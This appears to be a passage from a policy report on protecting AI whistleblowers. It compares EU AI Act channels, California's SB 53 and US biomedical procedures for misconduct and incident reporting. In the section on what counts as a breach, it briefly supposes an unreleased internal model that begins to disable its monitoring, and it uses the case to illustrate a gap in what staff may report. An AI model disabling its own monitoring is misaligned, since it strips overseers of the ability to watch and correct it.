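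AIWI found that three staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share her identity with anyone outside. It called the tool the first of its kind in the world and noted that the AI Office had voluntarily accepted the directive's confidentiality rules for national authorities. AIWI is not a neutral judge, because it had advised the Commission on the tool's policies. It also acknowledged that it could not check how well the protections work in practice.

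The AI Office also runs two complaint channels, both of which require a name. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes all three.

| | Whistleblower tool | Complaints tool | Downstream providers' channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it? | People with a professional connection to the provider | Any person or organisation | Companies that build on someone else's general-purpose model |
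| What may they report? | Breaches of the AI Act, including the duties on general-purpose models | Breaches involving AI systems that the office supervises, but not the duties on general-purpose models | Breaches of the duties on general-purpose models |
| Anonymous? | Yes, if they wish | No | No |

A university researcher who has never worked with a company but suspects that it skipped required tests on its model fits none of these descriptions. For the most powerful models, the EU's system relies heavily on insiders.

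There is little evidence of how much insiders use the EU's whistleblower tool for AI. The European Commission's page about the tool gives no usage figures. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 29 August 2026, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) does not mention any whistleblower report that prompted them. The gap extends beyond AI. In its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, calls for systematic publication of data on whistleblowing cases and their outcomes.

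### A researcher in San Francisco

The AI Act binds any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, but EU whistleblower protection does not cover all of its staff. According to Koivula and Koch, staff are protected only if EU law governs their working relationship. They think this includes people of any citizenship who work in the EU under a foreign contract or elsewhere under an EU contract.

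A researcher employed in San Francisco under a Californian contract may use the AI Office's tool, but the directive does not protect her from retaliation. If OpenAI learned that she had reported it for failing to test a model as the AI Act requires, and dismissed her, she would have to rely on Californian or US federal law for protection. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers reports of breaches of federal, state or local law, which does not include the AI Act. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General or a federal authority, so a report to the AI Office would probably not qualify. The immunity in the US Defend Trade Secrets Act covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials in the United States, so the company might also be able to sue her over the documents she sent to the AI Office.

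She could reduce the risk by reporting the same facts to the Californian authorities, if they also amount to a breach of SB 53. AIWI suggests she may also have protection through the SEC if the facts show that the company materially misled its shareholders. That requires a separate report, and AIWI advises seeing a lawyer first. Otherwise she depends on anonymity, and an encrypted inbox may not hide her if only four people knew about the missing test.

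This gap affects a large share of the people who know most about the leading models, because they work in California. It also affects staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, because the United Kingdom has left the EU and has its own whistleblower law.

### Twenty-seven national laws

Whistleblowers' rights in the EU vary by country. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* sets minimum standards, which member states may exceed. All 27 now have whistleblower laws, though several passed them years after the December 2021 deadline, and the Commission took six states to the EU's Court of Justice over the delay. Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) considers none of the 27 fully compliant. It adds that late states faced significant fines in these cases, but that no enforcement action has followed against states whose laws fall short in substance.

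The Commission's 2024 report found problems with the range of breaches covered, the conditions for protection, the exemptions from liability and the penalties for retaliation. An AI whistleblower would need these provisions in court. Countries also differ on whether authorities must accept anonymous reports and on how easily a whistleblower may go public. Some are stricter with employers than the directive requires. WeMoral's *2026 Report on Whistleblower Directive Transposition Across the EU* (2026) lists five countries that give companies less than three months to provide feedback.

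The directive lists in an annex the EU laws whose breaches it covers, and many national laws rely on similar lists. The EU added the Digital Markets Act to the annex when it adopted that law in 2022. The AI Act refers to the directive in Article 87 but did not amend the annex, so a country that copied the list may have a whistleblower law that does not mention AI. An employee there could argue that Article 87 applies directly because it is part of a regulation. Her employer could reply that the article only refers to a directive, which by itself does not normally impose duties on private companies. Courts have yet to settle this, and Koivula and Koch warned of a lag in some member states.

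Finding the right body to report to can also be a problem. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland, where several American AI companies have offices, had not yet designated anyone to receive reports about AI. Article 6 of the directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to national ones, so a whistleblower in Ireland should not be worse off for using the AI Office's tool, although Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection.

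The directive may change. The Commission is evaluating it and held a public consultation from January to April 2026. Many people the EESC consulted on visits to five countries thought its scope was too narrow. But Nowers and Terracol (2026), in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, worry about the "ugly risk of revision", because reopening the law could also weaken it.

### What counts as a breach

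The directive protects people who report breaches of law, including breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to. It therefore protects an engineer who reports that her company is about to release a model without required tests, but not one who reports a serious danger that breaks no rule. This would be a severe limit in an industry with few rules.

The AI Act reduces it by turning some dangers into breaches. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

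- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

These duties are broad. A systemic risk can involve serious harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo on OpenAI's weak security would have described a possible breach of the last duty if the Act had applied to him. Jacob Hilton's worry that a team would not get enough time to test a model properly would fall under the first duty. In both cases, SB 53 would require the employee to show either that the company had broken one of its published commitments or that the danger met the law's high threshold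 for a catastrophic risk.

The vague wording also helps whistleblowers, because nobody can yet say exactly how much testing is enough. A specialist who thinks her company has done too little will therefore often meet the directive's requirement of reasonable grounds for belief. But the same vagueness makes it hard for her or her lawyer to predict what a court would accept.

Companies can rely on an approved code of practice to show that they meet these duties. But the code has limited legal effect, so a company that departs from it has not automatically broken the law. SB 53 is stricter because a large developer breaches it by failing to follow its own safety framework.

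The Act is weakest on models that a company has not released. It excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research and development, and Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether staff may report risks that come only from a company's internal use of a model. For example, an engineer might notice that an unreleased model her company uses to write its code has begun to disable its monitoring. The danger could be grave, but the company could argue that the Act did not yet apply to the model, so her report was not about a breach.

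Even companies may be unsure what they must report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the Act may not have required a report that OpenAI sent to the Commission. A company risks little by reporting too much, but an employee who misjudges the law may lose her job.

The AI Office's invitation to whistleblowers adds to this risk. According to AIWI, the office welcomes information about possible breaches and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Some of these other activities may be legal. The office would keep an employee's identity confidential, but if her employer found out that she had reported a legal activity, the directive might not protect her.

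## How biomedicine handles allegations of wrongdoing

American biomedicine has separate procedures for different kinds of wrongdoing, whereas the European Union protects AI staff through one general law that covers many kinds of breach. A technician who suspects a colleague of faking data and a nurse who thinks a trial is mistreating its patients go to different people, under different rules. In both cases, the institution usually examines the allegation first, and a federal office can then check its work.

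### The rule on faked research

Part 93 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs research misconduct at every institution that applies for or receives research money from the Public Health Service (PHS), a group of federal health agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), has overseen these cases since 1993.

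HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) replaced the 2005 version of the rule. It took effect on 1 January 2025 but is mandatory only for allegations that institutions receive on or after 1 January 2026. Older allegations stay under the 2005 version unless the institution and the accused researcher both choose the new one in writing, according to CustomsMobile's *Application of effective date to research misconduct proceedings*. Institutions had until 30 April 2026 to send their updated policies to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), according to its *New ORI Final Rule Guidance Documents Released*.

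Research misconduct means fabrication (making up results), falsification or plagiarism. Falsification includes changing or leaving out results so that the record misrepresents the research. Under *General*, the opening part of the rule in the government's online code (eCFR), a finding of misconduct requires a significant departure from what the relevant research community accepts. The researcher must also have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so an honest mistake is not misconduct. The allegation must normally arrive within six years of the misconduct, but this limit does not apply if the researcher has since reused or cited the faked results for their own benefit, or if the misconduct could seriously harm public health.

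An engineer at an AI company who sees her team leader remove the failed runs from a safety test has seen something very like falsification, but she could use this procedure only if the company had sought PHS money for the work. This comparison is based on the wording of the rule, not on any author's proposal to extend it to AI companies. ORI published guidance on generative AI in August 2026, but it concerns scientists who use AI tools in PHS-funded research. Mondaq's *ORI's Guidance On AI Misconduct* (2026) explains that a scientist who hides or misdescribes the use of such a tool in producing data may be giving investigators evidence of fabrication or falsification.

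### From the technician's report to the hospital's decision

Suppose a hospital technician cannot match the blood-test results in an NIH-funded study to the machine's readings. She takes both sets of numbers to the research integrity officer, who runs the procedure for handling the allegation. The technician could also write to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which would assess the allegation itself or pass it to the hospital.

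eCFR's *Responsibilities of Institutions* sets out what the hospital must do next. The officer promptly assesses whether the allegation describes research misconduct, whether the rule covers the research, and whether the allegation is credible and specific enough to lead to evidence. The technician's numbers easily meet this test. A remark that the researcher's results always look too good might not. If the allegation passes, the hospital must open an inquiry. If it fails, the officer must record the reasons in enough detail for ORI to review them later.

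The hospital must then secure the evidence, including the machine's files and the laboratory notebooks. Whenever possible, it does this before or when it tells the researcher about the allegation, so he has little chance to alter anything. If he knowingly destroys relevant records after learning of the allegation, investigators may treat that as evidence of misconduct.

In the inquiry, the hospital decides only whether the allegation deserves a full investigation and cannot find anyone guilty. The integrity officer may conduct the inquiry with help from experts, or the hospital may convene a committee. The hospital has 90 days to complete it. HHS had proposed 60 but extended the limit after institutions asked for more flexibility. The researcher may comment on the inquiry report, and if the hospital decides to investigate, it must send the report to ORI.

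During the investigation, the hospital must interview the researcher, the technician and anyone else it has reason to think has relevant information, including witnesses the researcher suggests. The investigators need suitable scientific expertise and must have no unresolved conflict of interest. They must also follow up signs of further misconduct, so an investigation into one set of blood tests may extend to the researcher's other papers. The researcher receives a draft of the report and has 30 days to comment. A senior official, the Institutional Deciding Official, then makes the hospital's final decision.

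| Stage | Who acts | What they decide | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Research integrity officer or another named official | Whether the allegation fits the rule and is specific enough to check | "Promptly" |
| Inquiry | The officer or a committee | Whether to investigate | 90 days, or longer with written reasons |
| Investigation | People with scientific expertise | Whether to recommend a finding of misconduct, and against whom | Must begin within 30 days and end within 180, unless ORI grants an extension |
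| Institutional decision | Institutional Deciding Official | Whether misconduct occurred, and what the institution will do | Within the same 180 days |
| Federal review | ORI | Whether to close the case, make its own finding or settle | None |
| Appeal | An administrative law judge, then the Assistant Secretary for Health | Whether ORI's finding and proposed penalties are reasonable | The researcher must appeal within 30 days |

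If the hospital opened its inquiry on 1 March 2027 and took all the time allowed without extensions, it would have to send its decision to ORI by 26 December. AI companies often release new models in less time. The procedure works better for published papers, which a journal can correct years later, than for a decision about whether to release a model next month. But the hospital must notify ORI immediately if public health is at risk or if the research should stop, so ORI can learn of an urgent danger before the investigation ends.

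The hospital must prove misconduct by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the misconduct more likely than not occurred. Criminal courts require much stronger proof, but the penalties here are professional and financial. If the researcher claims honest error, the investigators must consider any credible evidence of it. If they clear him and he asks, the hospital must make reasonable efforts to restore his reputation.

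### What the technician can expect

While the case is open, the hospital may reveal the technician's identity only to people who need to know it, who may include journals, co-authors and collaborating institutions. The researcher may not attend her interview, but he must receive a transcript. In a small laboratory he could probably work out who had made the allegation anyway. When HHS revised the rule, some commenters warned that transcribing every interview would discourage people from reporting, and HHS now requires transcripts only at the investigation stage.

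The duty to keep identities confidential ends when the hospital makes its final decision. After that, the hospital may keep a technician's name private, but it does not have to.

The hospital does not have to tell her whether it will investigate, but if it tells one person who made the allegation, it must try to tell the others. It may let her comment on part of the draft report but does not have to. Biomedicine's procedure sets stricter requirements for how an institution investigates than the European directive or California's SB 53, but it gives the person who reported much less information.

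The hospital must also take "all reasonable and practical steps" to protect her from retaliation. This is a condition of its funding, and she cannot enforce it in court. She can complain to ORI, which handles retaliation complaints in its reviews of whether institutions follow the rule. ORI dealt with 18 of these reviews in 2025 but did not publish how many concerned retaliation.

### Review, sanctions and appeal

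ORI examines the hospital's whole record, including the interviews and scientific analyses. If the record is inadequate, ORI can send it back or ask for more evidence. eCFR's *Responsibilities of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* requires ORI to check that the hospital acted fairly, competently and without undue delay. ORI then decides whether to pursue a finding of its own. If it does, it must show the researcher the evidence and let him respond before sending a charge letter with its findings and proposed penalties.

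HHS may require a researcher found to have committed misconduct to correct or retract papers, work under supervision, or certify that the data in future grant applications are genuine. It may also bar the researcher from advisory roles, end a grant, or seek to recover the money. In setting penalties, ORI considers whether the researcher admitted the misconduct and whether they retaliated against the person who reported it. A separate HHS official, not ORI, decides under other rules whether to debar the researcher, which would exclude them from federal funding across the government.

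If the researcher does not contest the charge letter within 30 days, the findings become final. A researcher who contests it appeals to an administrative law judge, an official who decides disputes inside an agency. Under eCFR's *Opportunity To Contest ORI Findings of Research Misconduct*, the judge uses the existing record to decide whether ORI's conclusions are reasonable and free of serious legal or factual error. The researcher cannot demand further documents or add new evidence. The judge's ruling is a recommendation, which the Assistant Secretary for Health may change. The researcher may go to court only after this process, and ORI's findings have no effect during it.

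Under the 2005 version of the rule, an accused researcher could ask for a hearing at which the judge considered the evidence afresh. The written review that replaced it should be quicker and cheaper, and the researcher has already had a chance to answer the hospital and ORI. But he cannot cross-examine witnesses before the judge, so he now depends heavily on how well the hospital questioned them.

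The case of Daniel Andrade, a cancer researcher at the University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center, shows how the later stages work when nobody appeals. According to *U.S. ORI's first finding of 2026* (2026), published by Retraction Watch, a site that follows withdrawn papers and research fraud, he put false data into two grant applications, submitted in November 2019 and August 2020. Among other things, he relabelled measurements from a cell line as coming from tissue grown from cancer patients. The university investigated and ORI reviewed its work. In December 2025 ORI proposed three years of supervision and a three-year ban from advising the PHS. Andrade did not contest this, and ORI published its finding in February 2026, more than five years after the second application. The university declined to describe its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell how long each stage took.

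Contested cases can last far longer. Retraction Watch's *ORI sanction and news coverage prompts sleuthing, retraction* reports that ORI found Ariel Fernández, a former Rice University chemist, had fabricated data in 12 papers and several grant applications. ORI issued its findings in 2022, a judge upheld them in May 2025, and his 15-year debarment began in March 2026, about 17 years after the allegations arose. Ivana Frech sued over a three-year ban that followed a ten-year investigation, and she had served most of it by the time a federal court ruled for the government in December 2025.

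In another case that Retraction Watch reports, colleagues in a veterinary department at Washington State University found that a laboratory technician, Ryan Evanoff, had been inventing gene sequence data. Journals retracted two papers, and ORI later barred him from federally funded research for three years, although he had already left science.

Publishing a misconduct finding can also help outsiders discover more. After ORI announced in March 2026 that Chen-Yeh Ke, a former researcher at Mount Sinai in New York, had falsified images, the scientist Paul Brookes checked Ke's other papers with an AI tool that detects duplicate pictures. He found an image in a 2019 paper that matched one in an earlier study, and the journal decided to retract the paper. Brookes could do this because the papers were public. If an AI company disciplined someone for falsifying an internal safety test, outsiders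 would usually have no comparable record to search.

### How many allegations lead to findings

The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) publishes yearly counts. The figures for calendar year 2025 come from its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and those for calendar year 2024 come from its *Annual Report CY 2024* (2025). The fiscal year 2020 figures come from *Report on Research Compliance* (2021), a trade newsletter.

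| | Fiscal 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegations received | 204 | 713 | 446 |
| Cases opened | 34 | 117 | 147 |
| Closed before a full investigation | 27 | 39 | 50 |
| Closed with an ORI finding of misconduct | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Closed because ORI declined to pursue the case | 26 | 43 | 82 |
| Closed with no finding of misconduct | 8 | 31 | 43 |

The ratio of the two findings in 2025 to the 446 allegations does not show what share of allegations are true. ORI opens a case only after it receives a completed investigation report from an institution, so many of the cases it opened in 2025 probably began as allegations in earlier years. Some allegations also fall outside the rule, for example because the PHS did not fund the research.

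Institutions sometimes find misconduct in cases where ORI makes no finding of its own. In the recent reports, ORI declines to pursue such cases when it considers a separate federal finding unwarranted or the institution's penalties sufficient. If these cases are added to ORI's own findings, institutions confirmed misconduct in 84 of the 127 investigated cases that ORI closed in 2025, or about two-thirds, compared with 49 of 80 in 2024. These figures do not show the share of all allegations that are true, since institutions had already dismissed the weakest ones.

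The low number of findings may reflect conditions at ORI more than the amount of misconduct in research. ORI reported two findings in 2025, the fewest in a year since at least 2006, compared with a usual average of about ten, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025). The Trump administration cut thousands of federal jobs early that year, and ORI took its staff list off its website. An archived copy from March 2025 named about two dozen people. ORI has also had five directors in 20 years, with long gaps between permanent ones. HHS would not comment on whether it expected more findings. In 2016, another year with few findings, ORI's director said the number also depended on how many allegations arrived and how complicated they were. ORI closed more cases in 2025 than in 2024, but it closed most of the investigated ones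 without a finding of its own.

The drop from 713 allegations to 446 is just as hard to interpret. Fewer scientists may have faked data, fewer colleagues may have been willing to report them, or people may have taken their allegations elsewhere. Surveys of scientists are better than complaint counts for estimating how common misconduct is. ORI's reported backlog of cases from earlier years rose from 38 in 2024 to 231 in 2025. The cases opened and closed in 2024 cannot account for that increase, and neither annual report explains it. Still, ORI publishes far more about its caseload than any leading AI company does about reports to its own channel.

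### A complaint that a trial mistreats its subjects

The treatment of people in research falls under rules other than Part 93. If a nurse sees a doctor enrol a confused patient in a drug trial without valid consent, the complaint belongs first with the institutional review board, the committee that must approve most American research on people before it begins. If the doctor also forged the patient's signature or altered the test results, the research integrity officer might also have grounds to investigate.

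The main federal rules are the Common Rule, which many federal agencies apply to research they fund or conduct, and the Food and Drug Administration's regulations. Both require a review board to have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. The outsider matters because the other members may be colleagues of the doctor under complaint. No US law requires an AI company to submit a model to a comparable board.

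The nurse can complain to the board's office, her managers or the hospital's compliance staff. Patients can complain too, and their consent forms must tell them whom to contact with questions about their rights. The board can look at the consent records and demand changes to the trial. If the doctor is breaking the board's requirements or patients have suffered unexpected serious harm, it can also suspend or end its approval, which in practice stops the research. Unlike Part 93, the Common Rule does not set stages and deadlines for investigating a complaint, but it requires the institution to have procedures for promptly reporting serious or continuing violations, and any suspension, to the federal authorities.

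If the hospital ignores the nurse or she does not trust it, she can write to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), another HHS office, which oversees human research that HHS funds or conducts. OHRP first decides whether the complaint falls within its authority. If it opens a case, it usually asks the institution to investigate and reply in writing, and it can also visit. It then tells the institution whether it broke the rules and what it must change. A hospital that does HHS-funded research on people must give HHS a written assurance that it will follow the rules. OHRP can restrict or suspend that assurance, which gives hospital managers a strong reason not to protect a doctor who breaks the rules. In July 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, OHRP suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several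 days.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can act no matter who pays for a trial, because companies need its permission to test most new drugs on people and its approval to sell them. The nurse can therefore complain to the FDA even if a drug company funds the whole trial. The FDA may send inspectors to the doctor's clinic, the company or the review board. At the clinic, inspectors compare patients' records with the data the company received, check consent forms, and ask who did what. If they find serious problems, they usually give the clinic a written list at the end of the visit. The FDA can then send a warning letter, reject the trial's data or halt the trial. It can also disqualify doctors from testing new drugs if they repeatedly or deliberately break the rules.

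Losing the data may be the worst of these penalties for a company, because it could delay a drug by years. The FDA's route is a closer match for AI than ORI's because the FDA has power over private companies, but an American AI company doesn't need a comparable licence to release a model.

The regulations set no deadline for OHRP or the FDA to tell the nurse what happened. ORI's yearly counts exclude complaints like hers, so they cover only part of how biomedicine handles allegations.

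### Why institutions take part

Enforcement in federally funded research relies mostly on grant conditions. Every year, a named official must certify that the institution has a misconduct policy and follows it. PHS agencies may release research money only to institutions with an active assurance. ORI reviewed more than 6,000 institutions' assurance records in 2025. If an institution substantially or repeatedly breaks the rule, ORI can revoke its assurance, place the institution under special monitoring, have HHS take over its investigations, or publish its failures. A university with hundreds of grants would lose far more by covering up one faked paper than by admitting it, though some institutions have still handled their own cases badly.

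The rule also assigns duties to specific officials. The research integrity officer receives and assesses the allegation, the deciding official makes the final decision, and the certifying official is responsible for the yearly report. If a hospital does nothing with an allegation, ORI can ask each of them why. An AI company's policy can name similar officials, but they normally don't have to explain to an outside authority how they handled a particular report.

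A small company that lacks the staff to do all this can file a simpler statement with ORI, promise to report every allegation, and get help from ORI or another HHS office handling them. Small institutions made up nearly 62% of ORI's assurances in 2025, so the system does not require every participant to have a university's administrative staff.

The technician and the nurse get their strongest protection against retaliation from section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code, which covers employees of federal grantees and contractors, and of their subgrantees and subcontractors. It protects a person who reasonably believes that she is reporting a violation of law related to the grant or contract, gross mismanagement or waste of the money, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". She may report to a manager or other employee responsible for dealing with misconduct, such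 as the hospital's research integrity officer, or to a member of Congress, the agency's inspector general, a federal official who oversees the grant, or a law enforcement agency, among others. The section does not protect reports to journalists.

If the hospital dismisses the technician, she has three years to complain to the HHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog. The burden of proof is the same as in California's whistleblower cases, so once she has linked her report to the dismissal, the hospital has to justify it. The inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate, and the head of the agency has another 30 days to decide. The agency can order the hospital to reinstate her with back pay, compensation and legal costs. If the agency refuses to do so, or has not decided within 210 days of her complaint, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. No employment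 contract can waive these rights, and the hospital must tell its staff about them in writing.

Staff at a drug company that pays for its own trials do not have this protection unless the company also holds a federal grant or contract. Without one, they depend largely on the same patchwork of state and securities laws as AI staff.

Section 4712 can already protect some AI staff because it covers contractors in any industry. An engineer whose company sells its models to a civilian federal agency could go to that agency's inspector general about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody had broken a rule. The section requires mismanagement and waste to relate to the federal contract, but its wording does not require this of dangers to public health or safety. Her employer could still argue that Congress meant only dangers connected with the contract, so she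 would be safer if her concern was about the model the agency had bought. A separate statute gives similar protection to staff of Defense Department contractors.

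## How biomedicine makes institutions report accidents and harms

Biomedicine's procedures for allegations begin when somebody accuses a colleague or an institution. For accidents and side effects, American rules require the drug company, hospital or laboratory to report the event without waiting for an accusation, whether or not anyone is to blame.

### Drugs in trials and on sale

Before testing a new drug on people, a company normally files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. As the trial's sponsor, it must then follow the IND safety reporting rule (21 CFR 312.32). The doctors who run the trial must tell the sponsor at once about nearly every serious adverse event, even if they doubt the drug caused it. The sponsor decides which events it must report to the FDA.

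An event qualifies if it is serious and unexpected and there is some evidence that the drug caused it. Serious events include death, a life-threatening reaction, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the sponsor's brochure for the trial doctors doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer form. One case of liver injury can be enough evidence, because such injuries are rare and drugs are a well-known cause. One heart attack in a trial of elderly patients usually isn't enough, so the sponsor has to compare the number of heart attacks among patients who took the drug with the number among those who did not.

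The sponsor must notify the FDA and every doctor testing the drug within 15 calendar days of determining that the information qualifies for reporting. If the unexpected reaction was fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must notify the FDA within 7 days of first receiving the information. The FDA's *IND Application Reporting* page counts both limits from first receipt, but the regulation is binding. A sponsor that is slow to decide whether information qualifies therefore has more time to report, although it must review safety information promptly.

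Sponsors must also report risks that have not yet hurt anyone in a trial. If rats develop tumours on the drug and the finding suggests a significant risk to people, the sponsor must report it within the same 15 days. A company might hesitate to send the FDA a report that a patient's lawyer could use against it, so the regulation lets the sponsor deny that the report is an admission that the drug caused harm.

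Once a drug is on sale, the manufacturer must report any serious and unexpected reaction within 15 calendar days of learning about it, and other reactions in periodic summaries. Doctors and patients have no general federal duty to report a drug reaction, but they may do so through MedWatch or tell the manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass on the reports it receives from them, even if it doubts that the drug was the cause.

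If a medical device may have caused a patient's death, the hospital must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. The manufacturer must report to the FDA separately, so the FDA can notice if only one of them reports.

The FDA publishes reports on marketed drugs and devices in public databases, without patients' names. The databases contain duplicates and reactions that the drug did not cause, so the number of reports does not show how often a drug harms people. A sudden rise in reports of one reaction can still prompt a study.

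### Laboratory accidents

What a laboratory must report depends on what it was handling and who funds the institution. Suppose the bacteria in the hospital's shattered centrifuge tube were genetically modified, and the hospital receives NIH money for this kind of work. NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* explains that the agency's guidelines on recombinant DNA then apply to all the hospital's projects of this kind, including those with other funders.

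According to the NIH Office of Science Policy's *FAQs on Incident Reporting* (2022), the hospital must report significant accidents, illnesses, problems and violations within 30 days. Some accidents must be reported immediately, depending on the laboratory's biosafety level, a scale from 1 to 4 that rises with the danger of the work. At level 2, the hospital must report immediately if someone was overtly exposed, while at levels 3 and 4 it must also do so for a potential exposure. The two people near the centrifuge may have breathed in the spray, which is a potential exposure, so the hospital would have 30 days to report at level 2 but would have to report immediately at level 3.

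If the tube had held plague bacteria, the hospital would also have to notify the Federal Select Agent Program. The programme, run by HHS and the Department of Agriculture, registers and inspects laboratories that work with the most dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a laboratory to report any release immediately by telephone, fax or email and to send a full form within seven days. A release means that someone was exposed at work or the agent escaped its primary containment, such as a sealed cabinet. The laboratory must also report any theft or loss, even if it has recovered the material. Inspectors may arrive unannounced and copy records, and an inspector general can impose fines.

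The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* points out that, outside this programme, no overarching federal biosafety law carries enforceable penalties, and that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research. If a technician at a biotechnology start-up with no NIH support were infected with a modified virus that was not a select agent, the start-up would not have to report the infection to either programme.

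In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing its guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend them to all research involving biohazards at any institution that receives NIH funding, and require institutions to post their incident reports publicly for at least five years. A new national centre would collect data on accidents and near misses, remove identifying details and look for patterns. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the existing guidelines still applied in December 2026. Outsiders may currently have to request the reports. Judicial Watch, a conservative advocacy group, posted a first batch of 1,184 pages of incident records from NIH (2022) after a records request.

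### Incident reports under the AI laws

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers a similar duty. Under the text of the law published by CounselStack, they must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be the police or a public safety agency, and doesn't have to be the Office of Emergency Services.

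Large frontier developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The office must limit access to these summaries to staff who need to see them. California's public records law does not apply to the summaries or the incident reports. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report that combines and anonymizes the incident data and leaves out trade secrets.

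The office must review the incident reports that developers send. Members of the public may also report incidents, but the office can choose whether to review those reports. A contractor who tests models could report as a member of the public, but SB 53 would not protect them from retaliation.

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | A serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or a finding of significant risk | 15 days; 7 if fatal or life-threatening | FDA; also trial doctors for 15-day reports | Not individually, but many trials publish totals of adverse events with their results |
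| Marketed drugs: manufacturers | A serious, unexpected reaction | 15 days | FDA | Public database, without patients' names |
| Marketed drugs: MedWatch | Any suspected problem that a doctor or patient chooses to report | None | FDA | Public database, without patients' names |
| NIH guidelines | A significant accident, illness, problem or violation in recombinant DNA work | 30 days; immediately for certain exposures | NIH | On request; the draft policy would require public posting |
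| Select agents | Theft, loss or release | Immediately, with a full form in 7 days | Federal Select Agent Program; also police or other law enforcement for theft or loss | Yearly totals |
| California, SB 53: incidents | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for 24-hour notices | Anonymous yearly totals from 2027 |
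| California, SB 53: risk summaries | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by the office |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | A serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to property or a grave disruption of infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None required |

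New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, and the EU's depends on the harm. Under the EU's code of practice, a company has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, and 10 days for a death.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the drug regulation's clause on admissions, so a developer's lawyers may worry that an incident report could be treated as an admission. The law partly makes up for this by exempting the reports from public records law, so an injured person's lawyer could not get one simply by requesting it from the state.

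### How much goes unreported

Voluntary reporting misses most drug reactions. In a 2006 review, Hazell and Shakir collected 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated the share of reactions that went unreported. The median estimate was 94%. The studies used different methods, but the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%.

Reporting inside hospitals is not much better. In 2012 the HHS inspector general found that hospital staff had not entered 86% of the events that harmed Medicare patients into their hospitals' incident reporting systems, usually because they had not considered the event reportable. Even when the law requires a hospital to report an event to an authority, it cannot do so if its managers never hear of the event.

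Companies do better once they have received a report. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) examined about 1.6 million reports of serious and unexpected reactions that drug manufacturers sent to the FDA between 2004 and 2014, and found that about 10% arrived after the 15-day limit. The study could not count reports that never arrived.

The select agent figures are harder to judge. Laboratories reported 158 releases and 13 losses in 2020, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2021). The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) counted 273 releases, 9 losses and no thefts in 2024. The programme traced 231 of the releases to exposures at work. Laboratories provided medical checks or treatment to 945 people, and nobody fell ill.

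Most of the increase in releases came from unregistered laboratories, which reported 89 in 2020 and 190 in 2024, while reports from registered laboratories rose from 69 to 83. Unregistered laboratories are often clinical ones that test a patient's sample on an open bench and learn only later that it contained a select agent. They must report the identification anyway, which probably makes the exposure harder to overlook. The rise could reflect more infected samples, better reporting or both, and 2020 was unusual because of the pandemic.

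Losses are easier to detect than releases because laboratories must keep inventories. The Federal Select Agent Program found that eight of the nine losses in 2024 were record-keeping problems and that the laboratory recovered the material in the ninth. A needlestick injury doesn't show up in an inventory, so an inspector may never find out about it if the injured worker and the supervisor both keep quiet.

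### When the missing report is the breach

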